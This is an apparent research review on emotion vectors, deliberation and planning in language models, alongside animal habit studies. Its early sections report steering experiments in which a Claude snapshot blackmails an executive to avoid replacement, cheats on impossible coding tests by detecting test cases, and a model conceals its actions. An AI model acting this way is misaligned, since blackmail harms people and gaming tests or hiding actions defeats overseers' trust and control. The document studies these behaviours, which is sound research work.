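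The vectors responded to meaning as well as wording. In a user's message about taking the painkiller Tylenol, changing only the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers. But the vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that point, whether the user's, a fictional character's or the assistant's, rather than the model's own condition over time.

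To connect the vectors to preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between every pair from a list of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and the "hostile" vector showed the opposite pattern (−0.74).

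The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the size of the effect closely matched the original correlation. The model's stated preferences therefore depend partly on these vectors, although choosing A or B on a list is very different from choosing what to do over a hundred steps.

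### Steering towards desperation

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested higher-stakes choices in a simulated company, where the model plays an email assistant. It reads that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version was so likely to recognise the scenario as a test that it did not attempt blackmail. The snapshot blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting the same amount of "calm" raised it to 66%. Adding "calm" or subtracting "desperate" reduced the rate to zero.

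Other emotions had less predictable effects. A little anger increased blackmail, but strong anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which removed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. These results give some support to both traditional views. Strong anger ruined a plan, as the Stoics would have expected, but nervousness seems to have helped restrain the model.

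In a further experiment, the model had to write code to pass a set of tests that no honest solution could pass. It could report this or cheat, for instance by writing code that detected the test cases. Across seven such tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% when "desperate" was strongly suppressed to about 70% when it was strongly boosted. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% when it was suppressed to about 10% when it was boosted.

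When the researchers suppressed "calm", the model became visibly agitated, writing "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and asking whether it was supposed to cheat. Boosting "desperate" increased cheating just as sharply, but the written reasoning sometimes looked composed. In one run, the model noticed that most of the test lists were regular sequences, applied a formula for summing them, and checked only ten entries of each list before trusting it. That transcript showed no signs of pressure, so a calm tone is poor evidence that no affective process shaped the choice.

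In one transcript of a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had tasks left. This makes it more plausible that context anxiety involves treating a shrinking budget as urgent, and not only misjudging how much is left. But this is a single session, and nobody steered the model to test whether it would then stop early.

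### Urgency, belief or concept?

The "desperate" vector may detect something other than desperation. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the model represents kinds of situation, such as an agent running out of options, and that the vectors detect these because people describe such situations in emotional language. This would explain why a model steered towards "desperate" cheats without sounding desperate. Peiris proposes testing the idea on episodes in which another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, concealed what it had done. If the emotion vectors stay flat during concealment while other internal features are strongly active, then something other than the emotions drives the behaviour.

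This matters for deliberation because a representation of a situation can include beliefs about it. If steering makes failure seem more pressing without changing what the model believes about the facts, it changes how the model weighs its options. But steering might instead make the model conclude that it has no other way out, in which case the model may be weighing its options normally from a false premise. The blackmail transcripts offer a hint of the second possibility, since in one steered run the model concluded "It's my only chance to survive". Human fear often has both effects at once, and the published experiments do not distinguish between them.

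In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) also object that human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, whereas each pass through a language model performs the same fixed sequence of computations regardless of how active its emotion vectors are. They conclude that the model has learned to represent emotion concepts, but that this falls short of functional emotion. They are right about a single pass, but an agent that reasons in writing makes many passes, and the number can change. According to Peiris, Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview found that steering with emotion vectors changed both how much the model deliberated and how often it took destructive actions. Steering toward negative emotions tended to make it stop and think, while steering toward positive ones made destructive actions more likely. Changing how long a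 system deliberates is close to the role Simon had in mind for emotion.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that steering cannot by itself distinguish an emotion from the concept of one, because a concept can also influence text by helping the model predict it. Sofroniew and colleagues largely agree. They say the vectors are part of how the model represents characters, which it learned from human writing, and they don't claim that it feels anything. The "desperate" vector still seems to count as an affective process, since it marks a situation as urgent and biases what the model does, even if "running out of options" would be a better label.

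### Other models

Researchers have found similar representations in other models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) located emotion vectors in nine open models from five families. Steering worked in models as small as 124 million parameters, though the structure differed in kind from that of the largest models. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) mapped how three open models, including one with 70 billion parameters, arrange emotions relative to each other, but it did not test misbehaviour. In Mythos Preview, the "desperate" vector rose while the model was failing at a task and dropped once it found a shortcut, much as in Sonnet 4.5. The findings about blackmail and cheating still seem to depend on Anthropic's own experiments, which outsiders cannot easily repeat because they lack access to the model's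 internal activity.

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) provides the closest machine analogue of Damasio's patients. Glover gave a very small open model, Gemma 3 1B, good and bad experiences, and saved the emotional part of its internal activity from each. When the model later faced a related choice with only a written summary of those experiences, it chose well 52% of the time. When Glover also restored the saved activity, it chose well 80% of the time. The saved activity without the summary did not help. This matches Damasio's prediction that a marker turns knowledge into action but cannot replace that knowledge. However, the result comes from one small model on a simplified task, and the saved activity may work simply by strengthening the warning in the summary.

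### When a score only continues the text

A more general doubt applies to most research on machine emotions. In 2025 Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard 20-item anxiety questionnaire. It scored low when given only the questionnaire, high when it first read about an ambush or a car accident, and in between when a relaxation exercise followed the story. These scores may not mean that the story made GPT-4 anxious or that the exercise calmed it down.

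Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, offer a simpler account, which they call the extrapolation explanation. A language model's training text includes questionnaires, clinical textbooks and first-person reports of trauma. When a story about an ambush is followed by an anxiety questionnaire, the model can therefore predict anxious answers without having anything inside it that resembles anxiety. Laboratory rats don't raise this worry because they haven't learned from written descriptions of fear.

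Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to test this doubt. Before the experiment, the researcher shows the same input to at least two language models from other developers and tells them what the experiment will measure. Each model then forecasts, under several wordings, the result for a person who has read the text and the result for a model that has read it. If the forecasts match the size and direction of the observed change, the experiment cannot distinguish an anxious state from a continuation of the text. A match does not prove that the state is absent, because a system that had it would produce the same scores. If the forecasts miss a change that recurs across runs, researchers have reason to investigate the model's internals.

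They applied the test to the anxiety study. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all predicted the rise after the trauma stories and the fall after relaxation, including their approximate size, but were less accurate for individual stories and exercises. When Schulz and Scheuber reran the experiment on four models, two results did not match the forecasts. In the original study the score had also fallen after a neutral control text, a vacuum-cleaner manual, but that fall did not reappear. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score also fell further after the relaxation texts than in any forecast. Schulz and Scheuber count neither result as evidence of an anxious state, though they see the second as the starting point for examining that model's internal workings.

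Another study they discuss is even harder to interpret as therapy. Wekenborg and colleagues used written scenarios to induce sadness and anxiety in several models, and a mindfulness text then lowered the models' ratings of those states. But the same text also cut the ratings by more than half in models that had read no upsetting scenario.

Schulz and Scheuber also audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them. Seven studies induced no state. In 27 of the other 36, nobody had tested whether the model was only extrapolating. That explanation didn't apply to the remaining nine, because the system had never learned from text or every condition used the same input. Three studies compared a theory of a human condition with rival theories, but none was conclusive. Two AI models coded the studies, one after the other, and agreed on how to classify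 41 of them.

### Which of Anthropic's findings survive

The extrapolation explanation applies to everything that Sofroniew and colleagues observed without steering. Anyone familiar with human writing could predict that a large overdose of painkillers would evoke fear, that repeated failure close to a deadline would evoke desperation, and that a well-behaved assistant would prefer being trusted to defrauding the elderly. These observations show what the model represents in a situation, but not that it enters a state of its own.

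This doubt does not apply to the steering results. The prompt was the same in every condition, so differences in the prompt cannot explain why blackmail rose from 22% to 72%, or why cheating rose with the strength of the "desperate" vector. Schulz and Scheuber accept this for interventions in general. In long runs, however, the model reads its own steered writing, and frantic sentences may then make a frantic ending more likely. The composed transcripts are valuable here because their reasoning contains no frantic sentences to continue.

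Steering does not rule out the possibility that the vector calls up a character. The vector comes from stories about desperate people, so adding it may make the model play a desperate person and do what such people do in fiction. Schulz and Scheuber suggest telling an unsteered copy to act the character and comparing the results. In the coding tasks, an experimenter could tell the copy to behave like a desperate programmer. If the copy cheated with obvious panic while the steered model cheated calmly, the vector would be doing something other than calling up the stock character. Sofroniew and colleagues reply that the model does all its work by playing the character of an assistant, so whatever affects the character also affects the system. That is a good answer for predicting what the system will do, but a less satisfying one for deciding whether the desperation belongs to the agent or to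 a role it could drop when asked.

### What a test of deliberation has to control

A deliberating agent should respond to reasons, but pressure can affect behaviour in the same way as a change of reasons. Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the agent with 81 pages to write weighs the value of finishing. In one version a hospital needs the missing pages, and in the other nobody will ever read them. Both versions should have the same tone, because if the hospital version also contained pleading emails, a difference in behaviour might come from the pleading. In a second comparison, the experimenter should change only the tone, or steer the model's activity directly, while keeping the stakes, the deadline and the token budget the same. The time available must not change along with the urgency of the wording, because a real deadline is a good reason to hurry.

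Along with the final choice, the experimenter should record the agent's estimates and how it deliberates. Before acting, the agent can estimate how many pages and tokens are left and how likely an honest attempt is to succeed. If steering changes those estimates, the agent may be deliberating well from bad information. If the estimates stay the same but the agent considers fewer options or stops sooner, pressure has cut its deliberation short. If only the choice changes, the pressure either altered how much weight the agent gives each outcome or affected the choice in a way its reports don't reveal. The experimenter should also record readings from the emotion vectors, because the coding experiments showed that these vectors can affect behavior even when the transcript reads as composed.

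An especially informative test would change the consequences of cheating while the model is under pressure. Researchers could steer a model towards "desperate" and, in one condition, warn it that a reviewer will run the code on fresh data and reject anything that fails. If the model cheats as often as it does without the warning, the steering vector is overriding deliberation. If it cheats less, but still more than an unsteered model given the same warning, it is still comparing outcomes, and the vector has only biased the comparison.

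## Does solving planning problems show that a system plans?

Planning is easier to test than deliberation, because a short program can check whether a sequence of actions would reach the goal, whereas someone has to judge how well a system weighed its options. On one demanding set of problems, the best language model now solves more than the best software built for planning, although researchers were still arguing in 2024 that language models could not plan. But a correct answer does not show whether the system worked it out.

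### What makes a plan valid

Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition of a planning task, which has five parts:

$$\Pi = \langle S, A, \gamma, s_0, G \rangle$$

Here *S* is the set of states the world can be in, *A* is the set of actions, *s₀* is the starting state and *G* is the set of states in which the goal holds. The transition function *γ* gives the state that results from taking an action in a given state. If the rules forbid an action in a state, *γ* has no value there and the action is called "inapplicable".

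A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It is valid if every action is applicable in the state that the earlier actions produce and the final state belongs to *G*. A task is unsolvable if it has no valid plan.

The most common test problem is Blocksworld, in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on it. The arm, which holds one block at a time, can pick up a clear block from the table or unstack one from another block. It can then put the block on the table or stack it on another clear block.

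Suppose C sits on A, B stands alone, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. This plan works:

| Step | Action | Why the rules permit it | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | C is clear and the arm is empty | A and B on the table, C in the arm |
| 2 | Put C down | The arm holds C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | B is clear and the arm is empty | A and C on the table, B in the arm |
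| 4 | Stack B on C | The arm holds B and C is clear | A on the table, B on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | A is clear and the arm is empty | B on C, A in the arm |
| 6 | Stack A on B | The arm holds A and B is clear | A on B, B on C |

No shorter plan exists, since all three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions. The order of the moves also matters. If a system put A on B first, it could not then pick up B, because A would be on top of it. Its plan would fail at the fifth action, even though the first four were legal.

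Adding a third goal, C on A, makes the task unsolvable, because every block would have to sit above itself. Three blocks have only 22 possible states, so a program can confirm this by checking them all.

### Why researchers thought language models could not plan

A model that writes a sensible plan for a wedding may be repeating wedding plans it has read. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) therefore generated formal problems in Blocksworld and a delivery domain called Logistics, and used software to check the answers. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4, the best model tested, solved about 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. When the researchers disguised the problems by renaming the actions and objects, GPT-4 solved 4% with misleading words as names and 2% with random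 strings. The paper concluded that language models cannot plan on their own even in a simple domain.

*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes what looks like a clear case of recall. A language model trained to plan solved none of the renamed Blocksworld problems. It answered with actions from the original game, even when given the first step as a hint.

In September 2024, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported tests of o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model solved 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones, on which no earlier model had reached 5%. But it solved only 24% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

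### A language model overtakes the planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) set much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, some with up to 477 blocks. Each model received the formal rules, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

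Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner (a program that searches systematically for a route from the start to the goal), Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 when given half an hour per task. GPT-5 solved 205, DeepSeek-R1 solved 157, and the much older GPT-3.5 solved none.

The researchers then replaced the name of every action, object and property with a random string. This leaves the task mathematically unchanged, so a classical planner does just as well, but a language model can no longer use what it learned about trucks or blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only to 231, while GPT-5 fell to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 to 93.

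The disguise was not perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often identified the domain from its structure alone, for example recognising Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with every word replaced. Once it has done that, it can draw on any Sokoban solutions it saw in training. It recognised four of the domains in this way and never the other four:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, original names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Did the model recognise it? |
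|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |

Renaming lost the model seven tasks overall in the domains it recognised and seven in those it didn't. If its score had depended on recognition, the loss should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise. This is good evidence against simple recall, though the model may have used a resemblance without mentioning it. Also, nearly two thirds of its successes in the unrecognised domains came from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans tend to repeat the same pattern of actions. In Rovers it solved only about half as many tasks as Scorpion Maidu.

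### Planning while acting

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, but they tested weaker models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. They chose models without training in long reasoning because they wanted to know whether prompting methods and agent software could supply the missing planning ability. Their low scores therefore don't contradict those of Corrêa and colleagues.

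In the offline condition, the model received a full description of the task and returned a complete plan. The best configuration was GPT-4o with an instruction to reason step by step, which solved 78% of the 40 solvable tasks. In the online condition, the model acted one step at a time. It could query the current state at any point, but an inapplicable action ended the run. The best result was 40%, again from GPT-4o.

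Acting did not have to be harder than planning offline, because an agent could fetch the whole description with four queries, plan as it would offline, and then carry out the plan. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that such an agent would do at least as well as the offline planner. In the tests, agents checked the current state before only 7% of their actions, much like the bold robots in Tileworld that never paused to reconsider. Inapplicable actions ended about two thirds of the test runs on solvable tasks.

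Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, found the opposite pattern. GPT-4o wrote a correct complete plan in 20% of cases but chose the next actions correctly in 58%. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better step by step. A language model graded these answers, which is less reliable than formal checking. The reversal may also be because Sun and colleagues gave the models a record of everything that had happened so far, whereas the online agents had to keep track for themselves. Models seem to choose next steps fairly well when they have accurate information about the current situation, but to make mistakes when they have to keep that information up to date themselves.

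Bad counting, rather than bad planning, can also cause a low score on a planning test. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models to push one box along a straight corridor, which involves no choices. Accuracy dropped once the solution needed more than about 25 moves. The researchers believe this was mainly because the models miscounted the squares. Giving one model access to a classical planner helped only modestly, because the model often described a corridor of the wrong length, which the planner then solved correctly.

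### Goals that no plan can reach

Impossible tasks are a useful check because a system that only imitates what plans look like will produce a plan whether or not the goal is achievable. Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding one contradictory goal to each. Of these, o1-preview identified 27% as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54%.

The models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 runs (9%). Those runs covered just ten impossible tasks, and 13 of the 22 correct offline answers came from a single task in which a robot had no usable gripper. The models also called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs, so they attempted almost every task.

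Newer models are better at recognising impossible tasks, but still not reliable. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed from solvable tasks the tools that every successful run had used, then told each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly carried on in 23.5% of the impossible tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 54.6%, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better on the original tasks. The kind of obstacle also matters. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 rejected 80% of tasks with contradictory requirements but only 40% of those that lacked necessary information, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 72% and 19%.

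A model could also score well on impossible tasks by refusing too often. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rules this out with 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the best was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. Some of these tasks were ambiguous or risky rather than impossible, but the model that had outscored the classical planners still often misjudged whether to act. In a typical failure, an agent cancelled a customer's flight and only then found that it could not book another.

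Producing plans and recognising hopeless goals may depend on different abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models 1,040 questions about parts of planning, such as whether an action is applicable or whether a state is reachable. The statistical model that best balanced fit and simplicity assumed two separate abilities:

$$p = \sigma(\theta_1 - b_1)\,\sigma(\theta_2 - b_2)$$

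Here *p* is the probability of a correct answer, *θ₁* and *θ₂* are the language model's two abilities, and *b₁* and *b₂* are the question's difficulty on each. The function *σ* turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. The first ability, checking single actions and their results, improved with model size and longer reasoning, but the second, working out what can be reached at all, hardly improved. That would explain why a model can write good plans and still fail to notice that a goal is impossible. However, the largest model in the study had only 27 billion parameters, and the strongest models may not show the same difference.

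### Could a lookup table pass?

The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic reason for doubting that a system thinks just because it performs well. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers writing down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. A machine stores them all, finds one that begins with the conversation so far, and types the next line. It would converse as well as a person, yet Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking. Whether behaviour is intelligent therefore depends partly on how the system produces it.

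We can imagine the same trick for Blocksworld, using a list of every pair of starting and final arrangements with a valid plan for each. A machine that looked up its answers would solve every problem without working anything out. Three blocks have 13 possible arrangements, so the list needs only 156 entries. Five blocks, the most in PlanBench's standard set, need about 250,000, which any phone could store. Twenty blocks need about 10⁴¹, far more than any computer could hold.

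Block was arguing against defining intelligence by behaviour, so he needed only a machine that was possible in principle. Someone testing a real model can ask whether it could contain the table of answers Block imagined. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini 3 Pro solved newly generated Blocksworld problems in which it had to find and stack more than 100 blocks. Stored answers cannot explain its success on new problems of that size.

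Memorized answers can explain some successes on older, public tests. Cheng and colleagues found that several models still answered correctly after losing the tool they needed to get the answers, which suggests that they had seen the datasets in training.

When the problems are new, a memorised routine is a more realistic worry than a memorised answer. A well-known routine for Blocksworld is to put every block on the table, then build the goal towers from the bottom up. It always works, and in the three-block example it gives the six steps shown above. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro use it often.

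Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's successful solutions took about 47 tokens of reasoning per step, however long the plan was, which fits a procedure repeated for each block. They then put two of the required blocks in the same tower, so that the simple method of clearing one tower at a time no longer gave the shortest plan. The model still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved in the fewest possible steps fell from 21% to 10%. Even 21% is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the model tracks the optimum with near-perfect precision. The model seems to have had an efficient method for the simple layout and fallen back on a wasteful one when the layout changed. Bohnet and colleagues think it simulates the moves step by step, but they accept that it may only be repeating a pattern.

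Applying a routine to a new arrangement is still a modest form of planning. The model has to identify which blocks are in the way and order its actions accordingly, and people who know the trick do the same. But a routine can fail when the rules change. Researchers could test whether a model depends on the routine by limiting the table to two towers. The three-block example then becomes impossible, because the blocks can reach only four arrangements, none of which is the goal. A model that was only following the routine would still put C on the table at step 2, which the new rule forbids, while a model working from the rules should find that no plan exists.

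### A planner that nobody would blame

A language model could pass all these tests without being a moral agent, as classical planners show. One of them, Fast Downward, solved all 600 of PlanBench's Blocksworld problems in about a quarter of a second each, with or without the disguise. We know it plans because its code, which anyone can read, generates possible states and searches among them. But it accepts whatever goal the user enters and cannot assess whether that goal is worth pursuing. It would compute a route for a lorry full of stolen medicine exactly as it would for donated medicine, and nobody would blame it for doing so.

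Success on new planning problems refutes the claim, reasonable in 2023, that language models cannot produce valid plans without help. If the problems are large and varied enough to rule out memorized answers, the model's output must depend on the starting state, the goal and the rules in a way that carries over to unfamiliar cases. That is good evidence that the model can plan when it has a complete description of the problem. It is much weaker evidence that an agent built on the model will plan when it acts, since GPT-4o's success rate fell by about half when it had to take one step at a time. A valid written plan also does not show that the plan controls what the system does next. Researchers can test that only by examining or altering the system itself.

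## How can goal-directed action be told from habit?

A rat that presses a lever for sugar may press because it expects sugar, or because pressing was rewarded in that box before. As long as the sugar keeps coming, nobody can tell which by watching. Psychologists find out by making the sugar worthless to the rat and seeing whether it keeps pressing, a procedure called outcome devaluation. The same question applies to the agent that submitted 11 pages out of 81.

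### Spoiling the sugar

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published the classic experiment in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food pellet and got another kind for free. After the rats had eaten one of the two kinds, the experimenters gave them an injection that made them ill. The rats then returned to the lever, which no longer delivered pellets. Those that associated illness with the pellets they had earned pressed less than those that associated it with the free ones. The lever had never delivered a pellet that a rat already associated with illness, so bad experiences at the lever can't explain the difference. The rats must have combined two facts they had learned separately: that pressing produced this pellet, and that illness followed eating it.

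As Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues explain in *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), rats with a great deal of practice often keep pressing for food they no longer want. But when researchers disrupt the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, the rats' actions remain sensitive to this loss of value, called devaluation. Practice therefore seems to strengthen a separate pathway that can take over, rather than simply erasing what the animal knows about outcomes.

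*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes a typical modern procedure. On each of three days, a trained rat gets 40 free pellets and then an injection of either lithium chloride, which causes nausea, or harmless saline. The next day, it can press the lever for ten minutes but gets no pellets. The day after that, it can earn pellets again, so the experimenters can check that the nausea put it off them.

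The order of the last two tests matters, as an experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* illustrates. When pressing earned no pellets, rats that had received lithium chloride pressed as much as rats that had received saline, which suggests a habit. Once the pellets returned, the lithium chloride rats pressed less. They cut back only after encountering the devalued pellets again, but an experimenter who ran only the rewarded test would have concluded that they were pressing for the food.

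### Two ways to value a lever

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, trace the difference to two ways of arriving at an action's value. Under *model-based* control, the agent works the value out from a model of consequences, which is a record of what each action leads to. Under *model-free* control, it stores the value itself. ("Model" here has nothing to do with language models.)

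Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the standard mathematics. The model-based value of action *a* in situation *s* is:

$$Q_{MB}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s'|s,a)\,[R(s') + \gamma V(s')]$$

*T(s′|s,a)* is the probability that the action leads to situation *s′*, *R(s′)* is what that situation is worth now, and *V(s′)* is the value the agent can expect afterwards. The discount *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

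A model-free agent keeps one number for each action and adjusts it after each experience:

$$Q_{MF}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{MF}(s,a) + \eta\,[R(s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{MF}(s',a') - Q_{MF}(s,a)]$$

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent got and what it expected. The learning rate *η* determines how much each error changes the stored number. The formula has no term for which food the lever produced.

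Suppose a rat has two levers. Half of all presses on the left lever yield a sugar pellet, and half of all presses on the right yield a grain pellet. Each pellet is worth 10 to the rat, and nothing follows the pellet, so we can ignore the discounted term. Both levers are therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. Now the experimenter makes the rat ill after it eats free sugar, which lowers the value of a sugar pellet to −4. A model-based rat recalculates the value of the left lever as 0.5 × (−4) = −2. A model-free rat still has a stored value of 5 for that lever, because it has not pressed it since the illness.

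| | Model-based, before | Model-based, after | Model-free, before | Model-free, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left lever (sugar) | 5 | −2 | 5 | 5 |
| Right lever (grain) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the start of the test, the model-based rat prefers the right lever and the model-free rat has no preference. The experimenter has to withhold the pellets because they would teach the model-free rat to favour the right lever too. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single spoiled pellet would lower its left value from 5 to 4.1, and a single good one would raise its right value to 5.5. Without pellets, both stored values fall together. The second lever also helps the experimenter avoid mistaking queasiness for a goal-directed choice, since a rat that still felt queasy might press both levers less.

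### A test that can run for hours

An experimenter can spoil a rat's sugar only once, but the task in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) repeats a similar test on every trial. The player chooses between two symbols. Each symbol leads to its own screen 70% of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30% of the time. There the player chooses again and either wins money or doesn't. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the player always has something to learn.

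Trials are informative when a symbol leads to its less usual screen. Suppose symbol A usually leads to a pink screen and symbol B to a blue one. The player picks A, lands on blue by chance, and wins. A model-free player becomes more likely to pick A again, because A ended in a reward. A model-based player becomes more likely to pick B, because it has learned that blue is promising and that B is the best way to get there.

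| What happened last time | Model-free tendency | Model-based tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat the symbol | Repeat the symbol |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, win | Repeat the symbol | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no win | Switch | Repeat the symbol |

Seventeen people played 201 trials each, and as a group they used both model-free and model-based values. In the mathematical account that best fitted their choices, the median player gave 61% of the weight to model-free values and 39% to model-based ones. For 14 of the 17, winning reliably made them more likely to repeat a symbol. Ten showed the model-based pattern, including seven who also showed the effect of winning. People therefore don't divide neatly into those who plan and those who act from habit, and we shouldn't expect machines to either.

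### GPT-3 plays, and so do its successors

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, found signatures of model-based learning when GPT-3, an early language model, did the two-step task. They presented the task as text and added GPT-3's choices and the result of each choice to the prompt. Schulz and Scheuber (a different Schulz) cite this finding as evidence that a language-model agent can learn in a goal-directed way.

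The other results give little reason to think GPT-3 deliberates much. It gave the tempting wrong answer to all three questions of a well-known test of whether people stop to think. When told that 15% of a city's cabs were blue and 85% green, it gave a 20% probability that a cab in an accident was black. A system can evidently produce the model-based pattern on one task and still fail to use a fact stated in the prompt on another.

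*CogBench* (2024) tested more than 35 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on seven experiments from psychology. The models' choices became more model-based when the prompt told them to step back and consider the general problem first. This suggests that the balance between the two kinds of control isn't a fixed property of a language model, so testers have to report the prompt along with the score. Researchers still use the two-step task. It is one of 24 tasks in *S1CogBench* (2026), which varies both the transitions and the value of the outcomes.

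### Habits that look like plans

The popular two-step task has a serious weakness, which is that planning gives players almost no advantage over model-free choice. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated ideal players and found that a model-free player won on 55.8% of trials and a model-based player on 55.7%, against 50% for one that chose at random. A model-free score is therefore poor evidence that a person or a machine is unable to plan, because a player who could plan would earn no more by doing so.

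When Akam and colleagues made the transitions and rewards more predictable, planning did raise the win rate, from 59.4% to 64.9%. But some simple habits then looked like planning. One simulated player followed a fixed rule based on where it had last won or lost. It chose B after a win on the blue screen and A after a loss there. It never considered where either symbol would lead, yet its choices from one trial to the next had the model-based pattern. Akam and colleagues could tell this player from a planner by checking the influence of earlier trials, because only the latest trial affected its choices, whereas a model-based player's choices reflect several.

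A more sophisticated player also passed that check. It kept a running estimate of which screen was better and had a fixed response for each possibility. It won as often as the model-based player and its choices looked very similar, although fitting mathematical models to long records of play could still distinguish the two.

The same worry applies to GPT-3, whose prompt contained a record of earlier rounds. It could have picked up the rule "after a win here, choose that" from that record without representing where each choice leads. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a later experiment with animals that used a remedy that would also work for language models. The experimenters occasionally swapped the transitions, so that A now usually led to blue. A player with a fixed rule is then wrong until it learns a new one, while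 a model-based player can adjust as soon as it notices the swap.

### Stored predictions

Some agents respond correctly to devaluation without working through any consequences when they act. They rely on what reinforcement learning researchers call the successor representation, a stored table of how often each action will lead to each future situation. Carvalho and colleagues write the value of an action as:

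$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M(s,a,\tilde{s})\,R(\tilde{s})$$

*M* is the table entry for a future situation *s̃*, with later visits given less weight, and *R(s̃)* is what that situation is worth now. For the left lever, the entry for sugar is 0.5. When the value of sugar drops to −4, the agent multiplies 0.5 by −4 and gets −2, as the model-based rat did.

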